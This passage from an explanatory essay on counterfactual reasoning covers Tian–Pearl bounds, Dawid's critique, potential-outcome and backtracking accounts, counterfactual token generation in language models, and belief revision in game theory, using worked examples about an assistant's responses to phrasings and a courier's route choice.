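Beckers gives an example where a counterfactual probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and calls such probabilities "entirely unbounded". That is true of the assistant, but the other rows show that it isn't true in general.

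Jin Tian and Pearl published bounds of this kind in 2000. Their bounds also cover the case where we have both a randomised trial and records of what happens when people choose for themselves. Write X for the phrasing a user chose, Y for the assistant's response (1 if it accepted), and Y₁ for the response it would have given to phrasing 1. The trial gives P(Y₁ = 1), which is the sum of three shares:

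- users who chose phrasing 1 and succeeded;
- users who chose phrasing 0, succeeded, and would also have succeeded with phrasing 1;
- users who chose phrasing 0, failed, and would have succeeded with phrasing 1.

We want the third share. The records give the first, and the second lies somewhere between zero and the share of users who succeeded with phrasing 0. Subtracting, and dividing by the share who failed with phrasing 0, gives

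[P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0) ≤ answer ≤ [P(Y₁ = 1) − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0),

where we replace a lower limit below 0 with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1.

Suppose the trial still finds 50% acceptance under each phrasing. In ordinary use, half the users choose each phrasing, and the assistant accepts 90% of requests with phrasing 1 but only 10% of those with phrasing 0. People who choose phrasing 0 must be asking for things the assistant tends to refuse anyway. The probability that a request refused with phrasing 0 would have been accepted with phrasing 1 is at least (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.45 = 0 and at most (0.5 − 0.45) / 0.45, or about 0.11. The assistant would probably have refused these requests under either phrasing, and the records rule out model A.

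Even the results of all possible experiments usually don't determine the exact answer to every counterfactual question. Pearl's three levels "collapse" for a model if every other model that agrees with it about experiments also agrees with it about counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the models for which this happens have measure zero, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. A model drawn at random from a continuous range would therefore almost certainly not be one of them.

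The assistant example shows why the levels almost never collapse. When phrasing is assigned at random, the highest and lowest possible values of f are equal only if one of the acceptance rates is exactly 0 or 1. If we plot the two rates as a point in a square, the levels collapse only on the edges, which have no area. Experiments can still narrow the range of possible answers to a counterfactual question. In the last row of the table above, the answer is between 0.11 and 0.22, which may be precise enough for most purposes.

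### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should do without counterfactuals of this kind. Experiments can measure how often the assistant accepts each phrasing, and Dawid thinks that is all we need to decide what to do. He calls a claim about how this morning's request would have fared under the other phrasing "metaphysical", because nobody could observe that outcome or check the assumptions behind the claim.

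Dawid also objects to determinism. A response variable implies that each case has a definite response to each phrasing, including the one it never received. Pearl accepts this and prefers what he calls a quasi-deterministic conception of causality, in which probabilities reflect our ignorance of details. In a medical study, background factors such as each person's physiology, history and state of mind, and the time and manner of exposure, together determine the outcome.

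But in 2011 Pearl allowed that a response variable could stand either for such characteristics or for the unit's identity, such as a person's name. Beckers argues that this leaves Pearl with a dilemma. If the variable is just a label, it is part of our notation, and we shouldn't attribute it to the world. If it describes real characteristics, Pearl is assuming that measuring them would let us predict every outcome without error. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez called this "a very strong assumption of determinism".

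Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, show that such assumptions can be wrong without anyone noticing. In their example, a trial, smoking affects heart attacks both directly and through high blood pressure. The direct effect is the effect smoking would have if we blocked its effect on blood pressure. Pearl's model assumes enough about how counterfactual outcomes are related to calculate this effect from the data. Robins and Richardson construct a case where the calculation is wrong, although the model correctly predicts every experiment on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks.

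Pearl replied by describing an experiment that would measure the direct effect. Robins and Richardson show that this experiment involves variables missing from the original model. For example, a cigarette without nicotine could separate the two routes if nicotine affected the heart only through blood pressure and the rest of the smoke affected it only in other ways. A counterfactual that we can't test with one set of variables may therefore be testable with a larger set. If the assistant had a hidden setting that made it follow or reverse the phrasing, an engineer could confirm model A by finding it, but there may be no such setting.

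They also question whether the line between the testable and the untestable is as sharp as Dawid's position requires. Many experiments are unethical or impractical. Even when we can run them, we have to assume that the participants resemble the people we care about and that the experimenter's action was an ideal intervention. We can't fully test the second assumption either, as Omar and Sofia's dispute over setting B to 5 showed.

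The argument resumed in 2023, when Scott Mueller and Pearl defended using counterfactuals in decisions about individual patients, and Dawid and Stephen Senn replied with *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. The dispute matters if the assistant's owners consider a tool that rewrites every phrasing 0 request as phrasing 1. The acceptance rate is 50% either way, so on Dawid's approach they have no reason to care whether the tool is used. The tool changes no decisions in model B, but in model A it reverses every one, so everyone who would have got access is refused and everyone who would have been refused gets access.

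Dawid's approach is right if all that matters is how many requests succeed. It is harder to defend if taking access away from someone who would otherwise have had it is worse than failing to give it to someone who would not have had it. The owners then have a reason to want to know which model is true, though they may have no way to find out.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Counterfactual Realizability* that experiments can measure some counterfactuals, so Dawid's claim that "one can never observe" them is too sweeping. An ordinary trial assigns a phrasing without recording which one the user would have chosen. We could instead record the phrasing each user types, then randomly replace it before it reaches the assistant. This would tell us how often phrasing 1 succeeds for people who chose phrasing 0. In the ordinary-use example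 above, it would succeed 10% of the time.

That is a third-level quantity, which Raghavan and Bareinboim write as P(Y_x, X), and this experiment samples from it directly. Their main assumption is that each unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. With the best possible experimental control, we can then sample a counterfactual distribution if and only if it doesn't require any variable, whether in the question or influencing those in the question, under two different conditions.

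The question about this morning's refusal fails the test because it concerns P(Y_x, X, Y), which includes the assistant's responses to both phrasing 0 and phrasing 1 in the same case. P(Y_x, Y_x′), the joint distribution of the two responses, fails for the same reason. The four kinds of case are defined by both responses together, so no experiment that meets the assumption can measure their shares directly.

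Experiments can answer many useful counterfactual questions. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. To check for a certain kind of racial bias, the college needs to know how often an applicant would pass the first screening as a member of one race and fail the second as a member of another. The two decisions come from different mechanisms, so if the programs can infer race only from the applicant's name, the college can measure this by showing each program a different name.

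In 1,000 simulations, nearly half the classifiers trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness discriminated by more than five percentage points on the counterfactual measure. Those trained with the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within that limit.

An agent can also use such quantities to make better choices. In another example, someone wants to stay within a daily limit on social media and chooses each evening between a phone and a desktop computer. The platform exploits tendencies that also influence her choice of device. Following her inclination keeps her within the limit 65% of the time, and choosing at random raises this to 70%. If she notes her inclination and then picks the device that works best for people with that inclination, she succeeds 75% of the time. If she also logs in briefly on a random device and takes into account which advertisements appear,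 she succeeds 80% of the time.

### Independent potential outcomes

Beckers accepts Dawid's criticism of response variables but not the conclusion that counterfactuals are meaningless without determinism. He considers models in which every variable represents a real property of the world. The models must also be *causally complete*, meaning they leave out no cause that would make a difference to the variables they explain.

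Pearl assumes that if such a model still contains probabilities, we can always add more real variables until it becomes deterministic. Beckers gives an argument that we sometimes can't. Here is a small version:

1. At the most detailed level, a variable U takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and Y = U. Nothing in the world distinguishes between two ways of having U = 1.
2. A high-level variable Z records only whether U is 1. If it isn't, Y is 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the model containing only Z and Y isn't deterministic.
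3. To make it deterministic, we need another variable W that settles whether Y is 2 or 3 when U isn't 1. W must have at least two values.
4. W must be able to take either value when U is 1 as well, because Beckers requires that background factors can occur in any combination. But then there are two real ways of having U = 1, which contradicts the first step.

The argument relies heavily on the fourth step. We could define W as "whether U is 2", which is a real property, but W could then never be true when U is 1. Pearl's models normally require independent background factors, so he can't easily use this definition. He could instead replace Z with U. Beckers replies that this doesn't help unless we can recognise good variables without already assuming determinism.

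A deterministic detailed model therefore doesn't guarantee a deterministic higher-level model. If U was 1 and we ask what Y would have been if U had not been 1, the answer depends on whether U would have been 2 or 3, so we still have to weight these two realisations of "not 1".

Beckers solves this by treating the outcomes under different conditions as independent. Each case has two *potential outcomes* instead of one response variable: the assistant's response to phrasing 0 and its response to phrasing 1. We know the first from this morning's refusal, but that gives us no information about the second. The probability that the assistant would have accepted phrasing 1 is therefore its ordinary acceptance rate for that phrasing, 0.5, as in model C. If that rate were 90%, the probability would be 0.9.

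The responses to the two phrasings should be independent. For a refusal under phrasing 0 to be evidence about phrasing 1, something about the case would have to connect them, and a causally complete model already includes everything of that kind. Models A and B therefore assume a connection that corresponds to nothing real. Beckers admits that independence is an artificial device, which he uses to make the outcomes that never happened irrelevant.

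Beckers (2025), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, had already reached these answers without adding potential outcomes as variables. He drops the assumption that a variable's causes determine a unique value for it, and treats the actual case as evidence only about what its actual causes produced. The two versions agree on simple counterfactuals but can differ on combinations. After a refusal under phrasing 0, the version with potential outcomes gives a probability of 0 to the strange claim that the assistant would have accepted phrasing 1 and would have refused phrasing 1. Beckers's version treats the two halves as separate chances and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is a reason to prefer the version with potential outcomes.

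Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern independently proposed an equivalent account in 2024. Dawid suggested the same independence assumption in 2000, for models that include all the relevant causes. Beckers also cites a Russian roulette example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone can spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. If the six-chamber gun fires, that is no evidence about whether the seven-chamber gun would have fired.

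Independence is a reasonable assumption for the guns because each has its own spin. But if the courier model is incomplete because it leaves out the traffic, and we treat the outcomes by bridge and tunnel as independent, the probability that a courier who was late by bridge would also have been late by tunnel is 0.15 instead of 0.5. Similarly, if the assistant refuses this user's request because the file is confidential, phrasing 1 probably wouldn't have helped.

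Assuming independence is therefore justified only to the extent that we can justify the claim that nothing is missing from the model. Beckers acknowledges that this claim is often hard to establish, and thinks the best candidates are systems that people have built, including computer programs. He also has to assume that a model's variables account for all the correlations between them, which can be false when the variables describe a system at a high level. For example, if a cue ball strikes two balls and we record only that there was a collision, the fact that one ball went into its pocket is still evidence about where the other went.

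### Choosing a counterfactual conception

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, divides a causal model into two parts. The first, the causal graph and its probabilities, describes the effects of interventions, which we can usually test. The second, a *counterfactual conception*, describes how outcomes under different interventions are related in a single case. The modeler has to choose this conception, and De Lara does not try to identify a single correct one.

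In his example, patients in a randomised trial receive a dose between 0 and 10. Their health has a variance of 1 around an average that depends on the dose. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and her health was 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. How healthy would she have been at dose 6?

- If patients keep their rank, she would again have been 2.8 below average, at about 6.9.
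- If ranks are reversed between the two doses, she would have been 2.8 above average, at about 12.6.
- If her results at the two doses are correlated, but not perfectly, her health at dose 6 is uncertain. With the correlation De Lara uses, about 0.6, the average prediction is 8.0.

The three models make the same predictions about the health of patients in general at every dose, so the trial gives us no reason to prefer any of them. On Beckers's approach, we could infer nothing about Alice's health at dose 6 from her result at dose 4, and the average prediction would be 9.7.

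The first model has the simplest equation, in which health is the average for the dose plus random noise. Researchers often write equations like this because they are convenient, but De Lara points out that the equation already assumes patients keep their rank. Adjusting the coefficients changes the model's predictions about experiments, but patients still keep their rank.

He therefore specifies the two parts separately, keeping the effects of each dose fixed and letting the connection between a patient's results at different doses vary freely. For the assistant, the only free choice is the share of cases that follow the phrasing, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability we want is twice that share. The share is 0.5 in model A, 0 in model B and 0.25 in model C.

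This supports the charge that a choice can remain hidden in Pearl's models. De Lara calls the choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", although he thinks we need to make it because concepts like harm, credit and individual fairness depend on counterfactuals. It would be more precise to call it arbitrary relative to the experiments, because knowledge of how a drug works can make it far more plausible that patients keep their rank than that they reverse it, even if no trial could prove this.

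### Replaying a language model's randomness

Language models seem to avoid this problem because we can record the randomness they use. At each step, a network turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. A *sampler* then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The network is deterministic, so if we keep the sampler's random numbers and change the prompt, we might expect the output to be what the model would have written.

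Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that the counterfactual text a language model generates depends on how its sampler works, because samplers that produce tokens with the same probabilities can respond differently when those probabilities change. They use a *Gumbel-max* sampler, which draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. To generate a counterfactual text, they change the prompt or an earlier token and reuse the same random numbers.

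Suppose the assistant is a language model that answers with a single token, "accept" or "refuse". Each token has a probability of 0.5 under either phrasing, so neither the totals nor the winner changes. Every refusal under phrasing 0 would also have been a refusal under phrasing 1, as in model B. If phrasing 1 raised the acceptance rate to 90%, the method would give a probability of 0.8 that a refusal under phrasing 0 would have been an acceptance under phrasing 1. With only two tokens, the method always gives the lowest value for this probability that the experiments allow.

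Other samplers can give the opposite result. A common method draws a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the probabilities of the tokens in a list until the total exceeds that number, and picks the token where it stops. Suppose a sampler lists the most likely token first, and that this token is "accept" under phrasing 0 and "refuse" under phrasing 1, each with a probability of 0.501. The assistant refuses phrasing 0 only when the number is at least 0.501, and any such number makes it accept phrasing 1. Every refusal under phrasing 0 would therefore have been an acceptance under phrasing 1, as in model A, although the acceptance rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

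Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't determine the counterfactual unless we also fix the rule that turns random numbers into tokens and decide which random numbers go with which tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the original seed isn't enough if the two inputs have different lengths, so they store the state of the random number generator at each step. This ties the randomness to a position in the text. If the altered text needs one extra token to express the same thing, each later token gets the random number previously used for the token after it.

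Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel-max sampler for its *counterfactual stability*, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the original's. For example, if a model picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it would still pick A if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* notes that, as a result, these counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh run.

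They tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, by changing one token in answers to 2,000 questions. Reusing the randomness kept the rest of the text closer to the original than sampling with new randomness did, but the plot of a story could still change. In one story, a captain named Lyra finds a treasure island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the randomness, the story began the same way but ended with her reunited with a lost love.

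In another test, the models generated fictional people for a census, and Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex. With Llama, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The average change in income at a given step doesn't depend on how the sampler connects the two outcomes, but the number of people whose income would have stayed the same does, so that number could change with another sampler.

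Later work has used this approach in several ways. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) changes the model and infers the random numbers behind text the model had already produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recovered randomness to generate alternative versions of students' writing. For agents that move through a series of states, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives conservative bounds on what would have happened next, which is safer when we don't know the underlying mechanism.

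Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a model might have written under another prompt, we should simply run it again on that prompt. His reason is that every token depends on the prompt, so a different prompt would have given every token different causes. On his account, the original output therefore gives no information about the new one, and the assistant would have accepted phrasing 1 with probability 0.5.

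Beckers grants that a real computer imitates chance with a deterministic procedure. But suppose the procedure takes its seed from the time of day. Then "What would the model have written under the other prompt?" could have a different answer from "What would the model have written under the other prompt if it had been Wednesday?" Beckers thinks this shows that we shouldn't treat such details as part of the language model, and that the Gumbel-max method adds a preference for similar outputs.

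The method's preference for outputs that stay the same can be useful. Beckers cites later work by the same group that reuses randomness to compare language models with fewer samples. But this preference is a drawback when we want to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have made a large difference.

Software weakens one of Dawid's objections. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through a mechanism only once, but engineers can save a program's complete state and run it from that state under both phrasings. They can then see whether this program, with this sampler and these random numbers, would have accepted phrasing 1. The result is a fact about the program as a whole, and changing the sampler could reverse it without changing any acceptance rate.

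Running the assistant again avoids that dependence, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether the phrasing caused the refusals. If we reran this morning's refusals, half would become acceptances whether we used phrasing 0 or phrasing 1.

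## Whether the agent's reasons would have been different

In the original courier model, the route setting is independent of the traffic, so we could infer nothing else about the morning from a different setting. But most agents act for reasons, which often depend on the same facts that determine how the act turns out. Suppose someone always takes an umbrella when rain is forecast. If they had left it at home, we would naturally conclude that rain had not been forecast. An intervention blocks this conclusion because it changes the act but leaves the reasons unchanged.

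In a *backtracking counterfactual*, the causes of the antecedent would also have been different. An example is "If she had left her umbrella at home, the forecast would have been dry." Backtracking often seems to describe an agent more faithfully than an intervention does, but the agent's reasons could usually have been different in several ways.

### Why the past usually stays fixed

Lewis discusses a story in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him as usual.

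Lewis thinks the second argument is correct in its context, but that its effect is temporary. If someone then asks whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask for help, we say no, because we are again holding the quarrel fixed, and Jack would refuse him anyway. Lewis thinks the temporary change happens because cooperative listeners are charitable and interpret a backtracking argument so that it has a chance of being right. The wording is often a sign of this interpretation, since "there would *have to have been* no quarrel" sounds more natural than "there would have been no quarrel".

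His case for keeping the past fixed by default rests partly on how we normally reason. If he had typed different words today, the page would have different words on it tomorrow, but it is hard to say anything clearly true about how yesterday would have been different. We also freely use facts about the past when we work out what would follow from a supposition about the present.

The default also matters to his theory of causation, which analyses causes in terms of counterfactuals. If we let the past vary with the present, effects can look like causes of earlier events. Similarly, Halpern and Pass show that in the earlier example of the two rock-throwers, if Suzy would not have thrown without Billy, then Billy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking, although Suzy's rock broke it.

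Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* adds an argument from emotions. Smith stands on the roof of a twenty-storey building with only concrete below, and then steps back. His friend is relieved, because Smith would have died if he had jumped. Beth objects that Smith is rational and doesn't want to die, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and would therefore have lived. Her argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't make the friend's relief seem misplaced. Khoo infers that we normally understand "Smith would have died if he had jumped" without backtracking.

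An experiment published in 2013 by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues supports this. Participants learned that event A causes B and C, that either B or C is enough to cause D, and that all four happened. They then judged whether D would have happened if B had not, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). If A stays fixed, C still happens and causes D, so the answer should be yes. The average answer was 0.5 when this question came first, but 0 when participants had already considered whether A would have happened without B. Asking people about the causes of an antecedent seems to make them more willing to imagine those causes being different.

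### Where backtracking seems right

Would the United States have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had been president on 11 September 2001? An intervention on that date would put Gore in office with George W. Bush's cabinet and no inauguration. Most people who consider the question imagine that Gore won the election the previous November and then had months to choose his own advisers. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historical counterfactuals generally work this way, and that historians should consider only alternative conditions that were likely.

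Diagnosis is another example. An engineer who asks what would have been different if an alarm had stayed silent usually wants to know whether there would have been smoke, not what would have happened if someone had cut the alarm's wire.

But we can't allow unlimited backtracking. Khoo considers reversing the last two priorities in Lewis's similarity ranking, so that rough resemblance to our world counts for more than avoiding a small miracle. Under this ranking, if the laws are deterministic, the closest worlds where Smith jumps contain no miracles, so their whole histories differ from ours. In some of them Smith grew up depressed and jumps without a net. Beth's argument requires a world where a net has been added but Smith has the same character as in ours.

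On Khoo's own theory, the context supplies a past time from which alternative histories branch off, and a set of salient propositions that restricts which histories count. This describes how people who share a context can agree on an answer, but it leaves open what to do when the context doesn't specify which of the agent's reasons to hold fixed.

### The courier with a traffic report

Suppose the tunnel now charges a toll, so the courier uses the tunnel only when it expects the bridge to be slow. It takes the tunnel exactly when a traffic report predicts heavy traffic, and the report is right 80% of the time, whether or not traffic is heavy. As in the original model, traffic is heavy with probability 0.3. Heavy traffic always makes the courier late if it takes the bridge, but makes it late in the tunnel only if a lane is closed.

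This morning the courier took the bridge and was on time. We can infer that traffic was light and that the report was correct. How likely is it that the courier would have been late if it had taken the tunnel?

| What we suppose | Traffic | Chance of being late by tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| The route changes and nothing before it does | light | 0 |
| The report is still accurate, so the traffic was different | heavy | 0.5 |
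| The traffic is the same, so the report was wrong | light | 0 |
| We forget this morning's facts and know only that it took the tunnel | heavy with probability 0.63 | 0.32 |

The first row is the intervention. The others leave the courier's rule intact, so the report must have predicted heavy traffic. The last row uses the original probabilities. The probability that traffic is heavy and the report is right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that traffic is light and the report is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Given that the courier took the tunnel, the probability of heavy traffic is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. A lane is closed half the time, so we multiply by 0.5 to get about 0.32.

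Which answer we need depends on why we are asking. The courier itself needs the intervention when it decides on a route. In the records, 32% of tunnel trips are late but only about 10% of bridge trips, because the courier uses the tunnel on bad mornings. A courier that judged the tunnel by the last row would avoid it even if the toll were abolished, although there is no morning on which the tunnel would make it late and the bridge would not. (Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning carries over to Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.)

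A manager who asks what would have had to be different that morning for the courier to take the tunnel is asking about the courier's reasons, and has to backtrack from the choice to its causes. The manager must then decide how likely it is that the traffic would have been different, compared with how likely it is that the report would have been wrong.

### A distribution over alternative backgrounds

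In a deterministic model, an event can turn out differently only if an equation fails or the background factors have different values. Pearl's method overrides an equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general formal account of the alternative, in which every equation holds and the background factors change.

This requires something that Pearl's models don't contain, which they call a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(u\* | u). For each actual setting u of the background factors, it gives a probability to every alternative setting u\*. Someone has to choose it, and it supplies the weights. To find the probability of an outcome had X been x\*, given evidence z, we follow three steps:

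1. *Cross-world abduction.* Give each pair of an actual and an alternative background the probability P(u) × P_B(u\* | u). Discard every pair unless u produces the evidence z and u\* produces X = x\*, then rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
2. *Marginalisation.* For each alternative background, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.
3. *Prediction.* Run the original equations on the alternative backgrounds and read off the outcome.

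In the courier example, we know from the evidence that traffic was light and the report was right. The courier would have taken the tunnel only if traffic had been heavy and the report right, or traffic light and the report wrong. If the backtracking conditional gives these two cases probabilities h and m, and we treat the tunnel lane as independent of both, the chance of a late arrival is 0.5 × h / (h + m), which depends only on the ratio of h to m.

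Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the conditional. The simplest ignores what actually happened and uses the prior probabilities, which gives 0.32. Another makes an alternative less likely the further it is from the actual background. If we measure distance by the number of factors that change, the two alternatives are equally far, because each changes one factor, and the answer is 0.25.

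The psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a compromise in 2015. Each background factor keeps its actual value with probability s, called its *stability*, and otherwise we redraw it from its prior. For the courier, this gives

h = 0.3(1 − s) × [s + 0.8(1 − s)] and m = 0.2(1 − s) × [s + 0.7(1 − s)].

The chance of being late is 0.32 when s is 0, about 0.31 when s is 0.5, and close to 0.30 when s is near 1. (If s is exactly 1, nothing can change and the question has no answer.) So it hardly matters how stable the background is, provided that the traffic and the report are equally stable. If we let the traffic vary but fix the report's accuracy, the chance becomes 0.5. If we fix the traffic and let the report's accuracy vary, it becomes 0. We can learn from the records how often each factor takes each value, but not which factor would have been different this morning.

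The same happens with continuous quantities. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, X is noise, Y is X plus noise, and Z is X + Y plus noise. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. If only Y's own noise had changed, Z would have been 3. If only X's noise had changed, Z would have been 4, because X also affects Z directly. Suppose the alternative noises follow bell curves centred on their actual values, and let r be the variance we allow for X's noise divided by the variance we allow for Y's. The average value of Z is then 3 + r / (1 + r), so the answer can be anywhere between 3 and 4, depending on r.

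An intervention on Y also gives Z = 3. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) shows more generally that whenever we can work out the background uniquely from what we observe, we can choose alternative noise that reproduces the result of an intervention. In such models, an intervention amounts to one particular choice of weights, which puts all the change into the antecedent's own noise.

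### When the equations decide, and when they can't

Backtracking sometimes gives a definite answer without weights. In the firing squad example, suppose the court's order is the only background factor and both soldiers fired. If one of them had not fired, and every equation still held, there would have been no order, so the prisoner would have lived. Intervening on that soldier gives the opposite answer, because the other soldier still fires and the prisoner dies.

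At other times backtracking gives no answer. If Y always equals X, no background makes them differ, so we can't use backtracking to ask what would have happened if they had. An intervention can always make them differ.

Backtracking also can't show what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare a model where X causes Y, one where Y causes X, and one where a background factor sets both. If X and Y are always equal in all three, every backtracking counterfactual has the same answer in each. Someone who wants to know whether changing X would change Y needs an intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore present backtracking as an addition to Pearl's method, not a replacement.

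They also describe how to combine backtracking with interventions by adding a switch to each equation that either leaves it in force or overrides it with a fixed value. The switches are treated as background factors, so the backtracking conditional gives the probability that each equation fails as well as the probability that the other factors change. An ordinary intervention is the special case where one switch overrides its equation and all the other factors stay the same. We can then say that the courier's route software might have malfunctioned, but someone has to choose how much weight to give that possibility.

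Psychological research suggests that people choose between the two methods by considering how an antecedent would have come about. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found in 2013 that people infer this from the context, the wording and how deterministic the mechanism is. Another group suggested in 2014 that people prefer to backtrack if and only if doing so makes the claim true, which is close to Lewis's idea of charity. We might learn from these findings which weights people use, but a habit of choosing whichever method makes a sentence true does little to justify those weights.

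### Attempts to narrow the choice

Later work tries to make the choice of distribution less arbitrary, or at least easier to see. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) point out in *Transporting the Past* that requiring alternative backgrounds to produce the antecedent usually leaves many possible distributions. They propose the one that needs the least change. Their method starts with the probabilities of the actual background given the evidence and moves them onto backgrounds that produce the antecedent, minimising the average squared distance moved. They describe this as a modelling choice that suits questions about the smallest revision of the facts.

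Their rule doesn't settle the courier's case. If we code each factor as 0 or 1, changing the traffic is as small a change as changing the report's accuracy or any mixture of the two, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.5. We could break the tie by measuring traffic in vehicles per minute, but then the answer would depend on our choice of unit.

Liu and colleagues also consider a version that requires the background factors to be independent in the alternative distribution. This excludes mixtures, because in any mixture the report is right exactly when traffic is heavy. The answer must then be 0 or 0.5, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

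A different approach, from *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026), is for the modeller to list the factors that may change and keep all the others at their actual values. For example, an explanation of why a bank refused a loan might hold the applicant's age and place of birth fixed. The courier's chance of being late is 0.5 if only the traffic may change, and 0 if only the report's accuracy may change. If only the tunnel lane may change, the courier could not have taken the tunnel. If both the traffic and the report may change, we need weights again.

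De Aguas and Jullum acknowledge that we can learn about actual backgrounds from data, but generally not which alternative to pair with each. When no pairing is clearly defensible, they suggest varying it to see how much the answer changes, or calculating bounds. For the courier, this would mean reporting a range from 0 to 0.5, which is less satisfying than 0.32 but makes it clear that information is missing.

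Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, treats the distribution as a description of how someone plans to change people's circumstances. For example, a company wants to know how working from home would affect productivity. It could subsidise home offices, offer flexible childcare or change its commuting benefits. Each measure would lead different people to stay at home for different reasons, and those reasons may affect their work directly. An employee who stays at home because of flexible childcare may have a very different day from one who stays because commuting has become expensive.

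Peña therefore calls the dependence on the distribution "a feature, not a limitation", since it lets the company compare its options. The comparison is only partial, because each average covers only the employees who would switch. Peña's answer is a good one when someone is planning a change, because the weights are then facts about what the plan would do, just as the weights in Pearl's taxi example were facts about the drivers. It doesn't help with the courier's trip this morning, since nobody was planning to change the traffic or the report.

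### An unexpected move in a game

Game theorists face the same problem when a player does something that nobody expected. Suppose player 1 can stay out of a game or enter it by move L or move R. Player 2 sees only that player 1 has entered, and then chooses a or b. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's:

| Player 1's move | Player 2 would choose a | Player 2 would choose b |
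|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Enters by L | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Enters by R | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 used L, given that player 1 entered. Player 2 expects 3p from a and 2(1 − p) from b, so a is better exactly when p is above 0.4.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. In one equilibrium of this game, player 1 enters by L and player 2 chooses a. In another, player 1 stays out because player 2 would answer any entry with b. The second makes sense only if p would be at most 0.4. But if player 2 is certain that player 1 will stay out, L and R both have probability zero. Conditioning on entry would then mean dividing zero by zero, so the expected course of play doesn't determine p.

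Although neither L nor R happens in this equilibrium, p still matters. Player 1 stays out because of what player 2 would do if player 1 entered, and that depends on what player 2 would then believe. The antecedent "Player 1 enters" can be realised in two ways, and p is the weight on one of them. The connection with counterfactuals is more than an analogy, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of how to revise beliefs in light of contradictory information use structures that closely match those in theories of counterfactuals.

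### Treating the move as a mistake

Reinhard Selten's answer, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), was to give every move at least a small probability of happening by mistake, as if the player's hand trembled. Entry then has a positive probability, and player 2 can condition on it in the ordinary way. The resulting test, described in Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *The ideas of Reinhard Selten*, keeps only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in games perturbed in this way.

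Suppose player 1 means to stay out but sometimes slips. Then p is well defined, but its value depends on how likely slips to L are relative to slips to R. If they are equally likely, p is 0.5 and player 2 chooses a. Player 1 would then do better by entering with L on purpose, so staying out is no longer an equilibrium. If slips to R are twice as likely as slips to L, p is 1/3, player 2 chooses b, and player 1 is right to stay out. Selten's test requires an equilibrium to survive just one pattern of ever smaller trembles, so both equilibria pass.

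In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson made players' beliefs an explicit part of the equilibrium. Their *consistency* condition applies to beliefs after every possible move, including unexpected ones. We give every available move a positive probability, calculate beliefs by conditioning, and then let the probabilities approach the equilibrium strategies. A belief is consistent if it is the limit of beliefs calculated this way.

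In this game, every value of p is consistent. To get a particular p, we can give L a probability of εp and R a probability of ε(1 − p), where ε is small. The probability of L conditional on entry is then p, however small ε becomes. Consistency restricts beliefs more in larger games. For example, two players with the same information must draw the same conclusion about an unexpected move by a third, but consistency doesn't identify what caused the move.

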